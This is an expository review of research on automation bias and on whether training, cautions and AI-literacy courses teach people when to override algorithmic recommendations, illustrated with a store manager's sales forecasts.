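In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on the simulation. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of ten faults for the rest. During the test, it worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth.

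Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but the difference was large enough to be statistically significant. The experienced students had also looked at the system's readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap nearly vanished (22% and 18% overlooked it), because the other students had learned from the first one.

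The training did not reduce commission errors. The aid's last diagnosis in the test was false, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. Before accepting a diagnosis, both groups checked on average about 60% of the readings they needed. The students had learned not to assume that all was well when the aid reported nothing, but they still trusted the diagnoses it gave.

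Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse pattern. When the aid gave false diagnoses in training, trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. People can therefore adjust their trust in each function of a system separately, which is encouraging for learning when to rely on it. It also means that trainers have to stage every type of failure they want people to guard against.

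Meeting one false diagnosis protects people against a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger version in 2010 with 88 students. Half met a false diagnosis at the start of their working session, after training had ended, and everyone met one at the end. Of the 44 students who had not met a false diagnosis before, 9 (20%) were fooled by the final one, compared with 2 of the 44 (4.5%) who had. It made no significant difference whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between.

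Of the 11 students who were fooled, 5 had looked at every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that some operators look at readings without taking them in, and that others notice the contradiction but discount it. Training people to check more will not help with either problem.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this literature, concludes that automation bias ["cannot be prevented by training or instructions"](S9).

 

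In the spacecraft experiments, failures in training cut some errors by three quarters or more, but 18% of the experienced students still overlooked the missed fault. These results are compatible with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* if "prevented" in that paper means "eliminated".

The spacecraft students learned to check one of the aid's functions every time, not to recognise the cases in which it fails. This works for them because the readings show whether the aid is right, and checking a correct diagnosis only takes some time. The manager cannot check Saturday's forecast until Saturday is over. If a few staged failures made her suspicious of the forecast in general, she could check it only against her own guess, and she might override good forecasts.

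### What the teacher has to know first

The methods differ a good deal in how much preparation they need.

| Method | What the teacher needs beforehand | Time for the learner | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen examples | Past cases with answers; where people and the AI each go wrong | About 10 extra minutes | Choice of cases to keep, but not clearly of cases to hand over |
| Lessons on regions | The same, plus how people use the AI untaught | 7 to 10 short lessons | Discrimination on traffic lights; nothing on exam questions |
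| Behaviour descriptions | The AI's accuracy on each kind of case | A line to read beside some cases | Correction of the AI in one group of birds; more reliance elsewhere |
| Practice on hard cases | Cases that people find hard, with answers | 80 extra trials | Discrimination, modestly |
| Staged failures | The ways in which the system can fail | Two failures within an hour's training | Checking, but only of the function that had failed |

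Teaching by examples or rules requires knowing where the person makes mistakes, as well as where the AI does. Mozannar and colleagues simulated learners who relied on the AI too much, and compared their accuracy with that of an ideal learner who always relied on whichever was less likely to be wrong, herself or the AI. Untaught learners fell 16.7 points short. Thirty examples cut the shortfall to 6.4 points when the program choosing them knew everything about the learner, and to 6.9 when it did not know her initial habits. Most of this benefit disappeared when the program did not know where the learner herself made mistakes, which left a shortfall of 13.5 points.

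A shop would therefore need to know how the manager orders without the forecast, and on which days she beats it. Its records won't show this if she has always seen the forecast first. For a few months, she could write down her own order before looking at the forecast, though that period may include only one or two bank holidays. The traffic-light researchers had a similar shortage of data, with human answers for only 400 photographs, so they trained a model to predict how people would have answered the rest.

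## Do general cautions and AI-literacy courses teach people when to deviate?

A trainer who doesn't know where an algorithm goes wrong can still warn people that it sometimes does. A general caution takes one sentence to write, needs no data and suits any system. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, point out a similar expectation in the EU's AI Act, under which people who oversee high-risk systems should understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them.

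Ibrahim and colleagues also list user education among the remedies for over-reliance. They want users to get plain summaries of how well a system is likely to perform, because few people know what a score of 85% on a benchmark such as MMLU means for their own questions.

The store manager can do better after reading a caution or an accuracy figure, even though neither contains any information about this Saturday.

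### How a caution can help someone who has learned nothing

Suppose an algorithm tells the manager, for each of 100 products, whether to order an extra crate, and it is wrong about 20 of them. She has some sense of which recommendations look doubtful. Sorted by how much she doubts them, they fall out like this:

| Her doubt | Recommendations | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 | 7 | 1 |
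| Moderate | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Slight | 27 | 3 | 24 |
| None | 50 | 1 | 49 |

If she follows every recommendation, she gets 80 products right. At first she overrides only when her doubt is strong, which corrects 7 errors and introduces 1, so she gets 86 right. After reading a caution, she starts to act on moderate doubts too, which corrects 9 more errors and introduces 6 more, so she gets 89 right.

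The caution changed only how much doubt she needs before she overrides a recommendation. She has the same doubts about the same products as before, so she is no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. A sterner caution that made her override on slight doubts too would bring her down to 68, which is worse than never overriding.

After the first caution she overrides 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 7, and 7 of the 80 right ones instead of 1. The gap between the two override rates widens from 34 to 71 percentage points, which a researcher could easily mistake for better discrimination. The researcher could avoid this mistake by calculating *d′* (d-prime), a statistic from signal-detection theory that measures how well a person's doubts separate right recommendations from wrong ones, however much doubt she needs before overriding. A *d′* of zero means that she overrides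 both kinds equally often.

As with the physicians' traffic light, the benefit depends on how often the algorithm errs. If it were wrong about 5 products in 100 and the manager's sense of doubt were just as good, the "moderate" row would hold about 2 wrong recommendations and 7 right ones. The caution that gained her three points would then lose her about five.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute tested cautions in a task that people can do well without help. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented syndrome from pictures of tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An "AI" labelled each of the first 60 samples. It mislabelled 10, all with the same mix of colours (40% dark to 60% light in the first experiment). The researchers kept these samples out of the first ten trials so that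 participants would not form a bad first impression of the AI. They then told participants that the AI was off and gave them 25 more samples to classify alone.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help reduce human error, and about half of them also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the caution but had no AI.

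The table gives the share of samples that participants got wrong. The second column of percentages covers samples where the colours were just as close but the AI was right. Figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Group | People | AI wrong | AI right, equally close | Same kind as "AI wrong", after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | | |
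| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| No figure | 59 | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | | |
| Caution | 100 | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| No caution | 98 | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3** | | | | |
| Caution, with AI | 81 | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| No caution, with AI | 84 | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Caution, no AI | 78 | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Students who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read no figure, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI phase. Students who read "80% correct" did not do significantly better than those who read no figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should stress the error rate over the accuracy rate, but the evidence for that is weak because the two groups that read a figure did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier research on framing is mixed. Vicente and Matute describe one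 study in which the framing changed how people used a diagnostic aid, and work by Kim and Song in which any performance figure, however phrased, made people less ready to accept an AI's suggestions.

When the AI gave bad advice, the general caution reduced errors by about 12 points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, and the 3-point reduction could easily be chance. The average reduction across the two is roughly eight or nine points. This may slightly overstate the caution's effect, because the people who did not get it had just read a sentence praising AI, with nothing to balance it.

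The caution did not lead people to reject much more of the good advice in either experiment. This differs from the manager's case, where a caution raised both kinds of override, probably because these participants could check the advice by looking at the sample. The caution did not indicate which samples the AI got wrong, but someone who remembers that the AI can err looks harder at the cells, and in this task that is usually enough to find the answer.

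### Assisted people still did worse than people working alone

In the third experiment, someone who followed the AI on all 60 samples would have made 10 mistakes. Summed over all the kinds of sample, the error rates come to about 3.8 mistakes for people who had the AI and read the caution, 3.9 for people who had the AI but did not read the caution, and 1.9 for people without the AI. So people with the AI caught most of its errors but still made about twice as many mistakes as they probably would have alone, whether or not they had read the caution.

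The AI helped people on the equally close samples where it was right. They erred 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 13% for people working alone. But they lost far more accuracy than they gained on the samples where it was wrong.

People kept making the AI's errors after the researchers switched it off. Those who had used it without a caution misclassified 24% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 15% for people who had read the caution and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the uncautioned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the caution protects people from picking up its bias. As with the two framings, the direct comparison is less convincing, because the cautioned and uncautioned groups did not differ significantly from each other. On new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells,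 which have no right answer, people who had used the AI leaned towards its mistaken diagnosis more than people who hadn't, and none of the three experiments gave good evidence that a caution reduced this.

Participants also had a fair idea of how often the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, those who noticed errors estimated the error rate at 20% if they had read the caution and 19.3% if they had not, close to the true 16.7%. In the first experiment, the students who read no accuracy figure gave the most accurate estimate of the three groups but made the most mistakes. Many proposals for user education would give people an accuracy figure, but these participants had roughly worked it out for themselves and did not know how to use it.

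### When people cannot check the answer by looking

Few real decisions are as easy to check as these tissue samples. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, used maths puzzles, which people may have to solve to be sure that an answer is wrong. They randomly gave some high-school seniors a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

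Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, the text did make them reject more of the correct ones. If it had simply made students more willing to override recommendations, they should have rejected more of both kinds, so the trial may have been too small to detect a small increase in rejections of the wrong ones. But the results give no sign that students became better at telling which recommendations to doubt.

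Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images of geometric shapes with advice from an AI whose quality they deliberately lowered during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research centre that ran the project, reports that calling for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to make it worse. This counts against general cautions, because more doubt should have helped as the AI got worse.

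Cautions can also make people distrust a good system. Gaba and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, found that people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias. The warning could outweigh what people had seen of the model's performance. Vicente and Matute therefore advise developers to match a caution to the system's real accuracy, but few developers could do this for every setting where the system will be used.

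Training people to use a tool well may even make them do worse on tasks where the tool is weak. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published in 2023 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They designed one of the tasks, a business problem, so that GPT-4, then the leading model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the correct answer, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, with videos and written advice.

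The difference between the two groups with GPT-4 is small enough that chance could explain some of it, and later models might not fail on that problem. Still, the direction makes sense, because people who have just learned how to get good answers from a model have a reason to use it more and trust its answers, and an overview of prompting gives them no reason to doubt it on this particular problem.

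### Physicians after twenty hours of training

A longer course should teach people when to deviate better than a sentence or a page of text does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use their usual resources and either consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

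The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to error-free recommendations and the other half to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
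| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, where the reasoning score must have dropped by about 28 points and the share of correct first choices by about 37. The loss per consultation was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The similar rates suggest that flawed advice did not discourage physicians from using the chatbot, either because they missed the errors or because the errors did not lower their trust in it.

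The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. It cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had it and the researchers randomised only the errors. The trained physicians lost 14 points. Untrained physicians might have lost 25, in which case the course helped a lot, or they might have lost the same 14. To find out, researchers would need four groups, trained and untrained, each with flawed or error-free advice, so that they could compare the loss with and without training. They would also need far more than 44 people, since a difference between two differences is hard to estimate. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 licensed physicians, leaves the same question open because all of them had training too.

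There was no group without ChatGPT either, so nobody knows whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The course seems to have left room for improvement, because case-by-case cues raised the scores of similarly trained physicians in the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues.

### A workshop for pupils

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared taught and untaught people. A two-hour workshop in a French middle school, for pupils aged about 13 to 15, explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then practised in small groups on topics unrelated to the later test. They predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

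Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not each worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which the pupil could use or replace. Replacing it was a way of deviating from a recommendation. Half of the prompts contained the information the chatbot needed and the other half left out something important, but nobody told the pupils this.

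| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| *d′* for telling good prompts from poor | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop made pupils less willing to accept suggested prompts overall, and most of the drop was for poor prompts. But the difference in discrimination (*d′*) was not significant (*p* = 0.15), and neither was the direct test of whether the workshop's effect depended on prompt quality. The study gives stronger evidence that pupils became readier to reject prompts than that they became better at choosing which to reject. With 116 pupils, it could have missed a moderate gain in discrimination.

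Pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. They were more likely to call an answer correct when the prompt behind it was good than when it was poor, and this gap was larger than among the other pupils. But the comparison covers only problems where the pupil accepted the suggested prompt. The workshop changed which prompts pupils accepted, so some of the difference may come from the two groups judging slightly different mixes of answers.

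What happened after a rejection may matter more. When pupils who had not attended the workshop replaced a good prompt, their answers scored 4.3 points out of 20 lower than when they kept one. Among pupils who had attended, replacing a good prompt did not lower scores on average. The workshop seems to have taught them to write better replacements. Training can therefore help a person who chooses her deviations no better than before, if her bad deviations do less harm. For the store manager, this would be like learning to change an order by 5 tubs where she used to change it by 30.

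The design leaves some doubt about all of these differences. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomising pupils. They also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test two days later. The remaining workshop pupils had therefore turned up twice, and may have been slightly keener than the others. Their attitudes to AI did not differ reliably from the others' beforehand, but the researchers had no measure of how good they were at science.

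Pupils' self-reported knowledge of AI, and how well they said they monitored their thinking, predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores. The correlation between the AI questionnaire and the final score was 0.01. Many AI-literacy courses measure success with similar questionnaires, so they could report gains without changing anyone's decisions.

### Courses that make people harder to persuade

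The *LLMimic* tutorial has people play a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing between responses according to a reward. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 274 American adults to either this tutorial or a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, hand over money for no stated cause, or choose a "featured" hotel.

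The tutorial reduced the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 4% to 65%). If the chatbot had succeeded with half of the video group, a 42% reduction in odds would mean it succeeded with about 37% of the tutorial group.

The tutorial group gave in less often in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, whereas people who had learned to discriminate should have resisted the swindler more than the charity. Fan and colleagues point to some selectivity in the amounts. Among people who paid, the tutorial group gave the charity more than the video group did (about $72 against $63) and the swindler less ($43 against $61). But the tutorial had already changed who paid. It may have put off the half-hearted donors and left the generous ones, which would raise the average gift without making anyone more discerning.

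Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust cannot explain the tutorial's effect on behaviour. People may have learned to recognise sales techniques, which a charity and a swindler may both use. This would make them warier of both without helping them judge which request deserved their money.

### Teaching people about their own ability

A person deciding whether to override an algorithm compares its judgement with her own, and she can misjudge either. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment that tried to correct both errors. In it, 249 people solved logical-reasoning problems with AI advice. Some went through a tutorial that showed them the advice could be wrong and helped them judge their own performance.

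The researchers found that people who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. The tutorial helped them judge their performance more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately. But it may have harmed people who had underestimated themselves, whose reliance tended to become less appropriate afterwards.

One likely explanation is that the same lesson moved the two groups in opposite directions. An overconfident person who learns that she got several problems wrong has a reason to listen to the AI more. An underconfident person learns that she is better than she thought and that the AI makes mistakes, and both give her a reason to follow its advice less, perhaps less than she should. A trainer could avoid this by asking people to solve some problems and guess their score, then giving the tutorial only to those who guessed too high.

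Knowing more about AI does not seem to eliminate overconfidence by itself. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated by more. The study compared people by what they already knew, so it cannot show that teaching people about AI would make them overconfident. It does suggest that an AI-literacy score is a poor way to identify people who can safely decide when to override AI recommendations.

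## Does the learning survive new cases, time and a changed algorithm?

Suppose a course teaches the store manager one accurate rule, to ignore the forecast on bank holidays. The rule is worth having only if it still helps after something changes. Each kind of change tests a different part of what she learned.

| What has changed since the lesson | Example |
|---|---|
| The case | A bank holiday that was not in the lesson |
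| The population the cases come from | She moves to a seaside shop where most customers are tourists |
| The task | She starts using a second algorithm, which plans staff shifts |
| The date | The next bank holiday is four months away |
| The algorithm | Head office retrains the forecast, and it now handles bank holidays well |

### New cases of the same kind

Researchers usually test people on cases that were not in the lessons, so most of the gains from teaching are gains on new cases. But the new cases tend to come from the same pool as the old ones. In Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag's experiment with Wikipedia questions, a worker who had written down that the AI was bad at chemistry only had to recognise another chemistry question. Such a test is fair for workplaces where future cases will resemble past ones.

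Bad habits carry over to new cases too, as they did among Vicente and Matute's participants once the AI was off.

### Cases from a different population

Algorithms usually do worse on cases unlike their training data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) argues that typical experiments leave out these cases, where a person might have more to add, and so limit what the person and the AI can achieve together. Its own experiments include cases both like and unlike the training data.

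Such a shift can make a correct lesson harmful. Suppose an algorithm advises the manager on whether to order an extra crate of each product. It is right 85% of the time in her old shop and 65% of the time in the seaside shop, and she is right 70% of the time in both. Before any training, she follows it in a random half of cases, so she scores 77.5% in the old shop and would score 67.5% in the new one. A course in the old shop correctly teaches her to follow it every time, which raises her score there by 7.5 points to 85%. If she keeps the habit in the seaside shop, she will score 65%, which is 2.5 points less than she would have without the course.

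Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) is about how people rely on models under *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case's features and its outcome stays the same. Their *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022) is about whether lessons in machine learning affect lay people's reliance on models.

A run of hotter summers is a covariate shift. The manager could detect this by checking feature values, whether the new days are far outside the recorded range or just outside it (fringeliers). If customers instead switch to frozen yoghurt, she sells fewer tubs of ice cream on a 25-degree day than she used to, but the same check would miss the change because the day itself looks normal. To detect it, she needs to know something about her customers or notice that recent forecasts have all been too high.

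An experiment on this kind of transfer would need three groups. One would learn an algorithm's weak spots in one population ("it fails on bank holidays"), another would learn a principle for finding weak spots ("compare each case with the data behind the forecast"), and the last would get no lessons. Everyone would then judge a mix of cases from the old population and a new one, without being told which was which, and the researchers would report discrimination separately for each population. The weak-spot group might well do best on the old population but no better than the untaught group on the new one.

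### Another task

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people apply what they have seen an AI do to new tasks. The 577 American participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either all among the simplest or all among the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth.

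Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people cared only about the money they could expect to win, these bids would mean they expected to succeed 54% of the time after one failure and 42% after five. That is a fall of 12 points, while the success rate they had watched fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. Some caution in changing their expectations is sensible, because ten examples are not many and a participant's own prompt could also be at fault. People still seem to have learned less from the failures than they could have.

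Average bids did not differ significantly between cases where the tool had failed on easy diagrams (23 cents) and cases where it had failed on hard ones (25 cents), although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more. For deviating well, it matters more whether people bid less on the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong, and comparing average bids cannot show this.

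Moving from one diagram to another is also a much smaller change than moving from sales forecasts to staff rotas. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had seen an AI perform one task often failed to update their predictions of its performance on another. That is partly reasonable, since an AI's failures on one task may be weak evidence of how it will do on the next.

The manager's rule about bank holidays could even hurt her when she uses the rota algorithm. If that algorithm has a proper calendar of bank holidays but ignores school exams, she will override it on the wrong days. The habit of asking what an algorithm leaves out should transfer better, provided she has a list of the new algorithm's inputs. To compare the two, researchers could teach one group the forecast's weak spots and another the habit of checking its inputs, leave a third group untaught, and then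 give all three a rota algorithm that fails in different places. If it failed in the same places, a person who blindly applied the old rule would look like someone who had learned a general skill.

### Months later

Few experiments on using algorithms test people long after the lesson. The French pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study took their test two days after the workshop, and Raees and Papangelis found few studies that followed reliance over time. The closest evidence on longer periods comes from *debiasing*, training to reduce systematic errors of judgement in general.

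Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, ran two experiments with people recruited in Pittsburgh. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases and suggested ways to avoid them, such as looking for evidence against one's own view. Players also faced choices designed to elicit the biases, were told how biased their choices had been, and got practice. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), attributing people's behaviour to their character when the situation explains it, and thinking oneself less biased than others. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does.

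Participants took a test of how often they committed the biases. They took it before the training, immediately after it, and again online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

| | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias 8 or 12 weeks later | Share of the gain that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 46% | 35% | 75% |
| Experiment 1, video | 19% | 20% | all |
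| Experiment 2, game | 32% | 24% | 74% |
| Experiment 2, video | 26% | 19% | 75% |

Keeping about three quarters of the gain for two or three months is a good result for an hour's training. People's knowledge of the biases faded faster. On a test of recognising biases in the first experiment, game players scored 36 out of 100 before training, 59 straight after and 48 two months later. Video viewers scored 35, 69 and 51. The viewers recognised biases better than the players straight after training, but the players' own answers were less biased. So asking the manager to recite her rule about bank holidays may be a poor way to find out whether she still follows it.

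There was no untrained group, so every figure in the table compares people with their own earlier scores. They may have improved because they became familiar with the tests after taking similar ones three times, even though Morewedge and colleagues rotated three versions. About a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

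Familiarity with the tests could also explain the most surprising result. The first game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the tests measured those and three others. Players improved on both sets, and Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that the training generalised. Two months later, the gain was still 0.65 standard deviations on the untaught forms but had shrunk to 0.24 on the taught ones. Once the analysis allowed for earlier scores, performance on the two sets did not differ significantly. Training that generalises would normally help at least as much with what it teaches as with what it doesn't. An untrained group that took all three tests would show how much of the gain came from taking the tests.

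### Decisions that nobody announced as a test

*Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) compared trained with untrained business students. The students played a debiasing game about confirmation bias either before or after they worked through a business case in one of their courses. Nobody had told them that the case was a test of the training.

In the case, readers decide whether a motor-racing team should race. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* explains that the story and the payoffs push them towards racing, but careful analysis of the data shows that the engine is almost certain to fail. Students who had already played the game were more likely to choose correctly and withdraw. They also wrote fewer arguments for racing, which suggests that they spent less effort defending their first inclination.

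This is the best sign in this work that a short lesson can affect a later decision without a reminder. But it comes from one experiment with one case, in which the cautious answer was correct. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* treats the result as evidence that the training did not make students overcorrect, but a game that merely made students more hesitant would also have raised the share who withdrew. Ruling that out would take a second case, in which the data support racing even though the story makes withdrawing look right.

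Other evidence is less encouraging. Morewedge and colleagues report that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge, and that philosophers trained in logic reversed their choices in similar moral dilemmas as often as academics without the training. Several studies suggest that people don't apply what they have learned to an unfamiliar problem because they fail to see that it has the same structure as the problems they learned from. Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, say that when training does reduce a bias, the reduction tends to be modest and to have been shown only over short periods, typically a few weeks.

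Training against bias is also a weak guide to training people to use algorithms. Most biases push judgement in a known direction, so a learner can improve by always correcting in the opposite direction. A manager who follows forecasts too closely can't do that, because she should stay with the forecast on most days and leave it on a few. A recommendation is an anchor, for example, and Morewedge and colleagues' players were still less prone to anchoring twelve weeks after the game than before it. If the manager applied that lesson at work, she would probably move further from every forecast, including the good ones.

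The other difference is that the principles behind debiasing stay true. Large samples will still be more reliable than small ones in ten years, but the forecast's errors on bank holidays may be gone by spring. However, the manager uses the forecast every day, so each day's sales could refresh what she learned, whereas someone who played the debiasing game may never think about it again.

A direct test would randomly assign people to lessons on an algorithm's weak spots or to the same amount of ordinary practice with it. Half of each group would take the test straight away and the other half after three months, so that nobody learned from an earlier test. The algorithm would stay the same throughout. Researchers would measure how much the benefit of the lessons shrinks over the three months, which is a difference between two differences. Measuring it as precisely as a plain comparison of two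 groups would take twice as many people in each of four groups, or four times as many in total. The need for a larger sample may be one reason why studies stop on the first day. Researchers could also give a one-minute reminder to some of the people who had the lessons and are tested at three months, because a shop could cheaply do the same before every bank holiday.

### When the weak spot moves

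The manager may forget a true rule over time, and a new version of the forecast can make the rule false even if she remembers it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but the new version's errors fall on elderly patients. Some of her decisions will now be worse, even though the AI is more accurate overall.

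The researchers built a game in which players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers are random, so players can't learn to judge the objects themselves, only when to trust Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. Players can instead choose "compute", which always finds the right answer but earns nothing. Marvin is right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepts its answer makes nothing on average. To make money, players must learn where Marvin fails, for example on objects that are both blue and square.

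Suppose that Marvin is wrong on all 20 blue squares in a set of 100 objects and right on the rest. An update then raises its accuracy to 85%. In one version, it still fails on the 15 small blue squares but gets the 5 large ones right. In the other, it gets every blue square right but fails on 15 red circles. The table shows what three players would earn.

| | Accepts everything | Computes blue squares, accepts the rest | Knows exactly where Marvin fails now |
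|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | $0.00 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| After, failing on small blue squares | $1.00 | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| After, failing on red circles | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.40 |

The player who learned the old weak spot does well until the errors move to the red circles. Her earnings then drop to 20 cents, less than someone earns who learned nothing and accepts every answer. She loses money on the red circles because she trusts Marvin there, and she computes 20 blue squares that it would have got right.

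Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* if the new version is right wherever the old one was. The update that leaves only the small blue squares wrong is compatible, but the one that moves the errors to red circles is not. In their experiment, crowd workers played 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the 75th. Workers earned more with a compatible update than with no update, but less with an incompatible one, even though it also made Marvin more accurate.

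Their earnings settled again once they had learned the new pattern, which was possible because they saw the result after every object. A manager whose forecast develops a new fault that appears on four days a year might need several years to learn it. Her own judgement is also less reliable than the "compute" button, so she could lose on the old weak spot as well as the new one.

The workers had learned Marvin's weak spot by playing rather than through lessons. Lessons might make matters worse after an update, because people given an official rule have a reason to keep following it. Or they might help, if they taught people to expect weak spots to change. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of the study, found that simple weak spots with no randomness were easier to learn, so they would presumably be easier to relearn too.

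### Making updates less disruptive

Developers can measure how disruptive an update will be. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first model in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second models were better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

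There are reasons to doubt the 40% figure. A new model that loses 60% of the old one's correct answers can be more accurate overall only if the old one was right less than about 62% of the time. Bansal and colleagues measured improvement by how well a model ranks people by risk, which can rise while the number of correct verdicts falls. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a much bigger change than most updates. Still, the scores show that more data alone will not preserve a model's correct answers.

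The remedy is to change the penalty used to train the new model. If *L* is the usual penalty on a case, Bansal and colleagues add *λL* on every case that the old model got right, so an error there counts 1 + *λ* times as much as an error elsewhere. With a moderate *λ*, the new model kept more of the old one's correct answers with little loss in performance. Increasing this compatibility further led to larger losses.

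*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this idea to individual users, since an update only has to preserve the answers that each person has come to rely on. Using the best variant for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely between users. A shop chain with 60 managers and one forecast would probably find it simpler to tell the managers what had changed than to personalise the updates.

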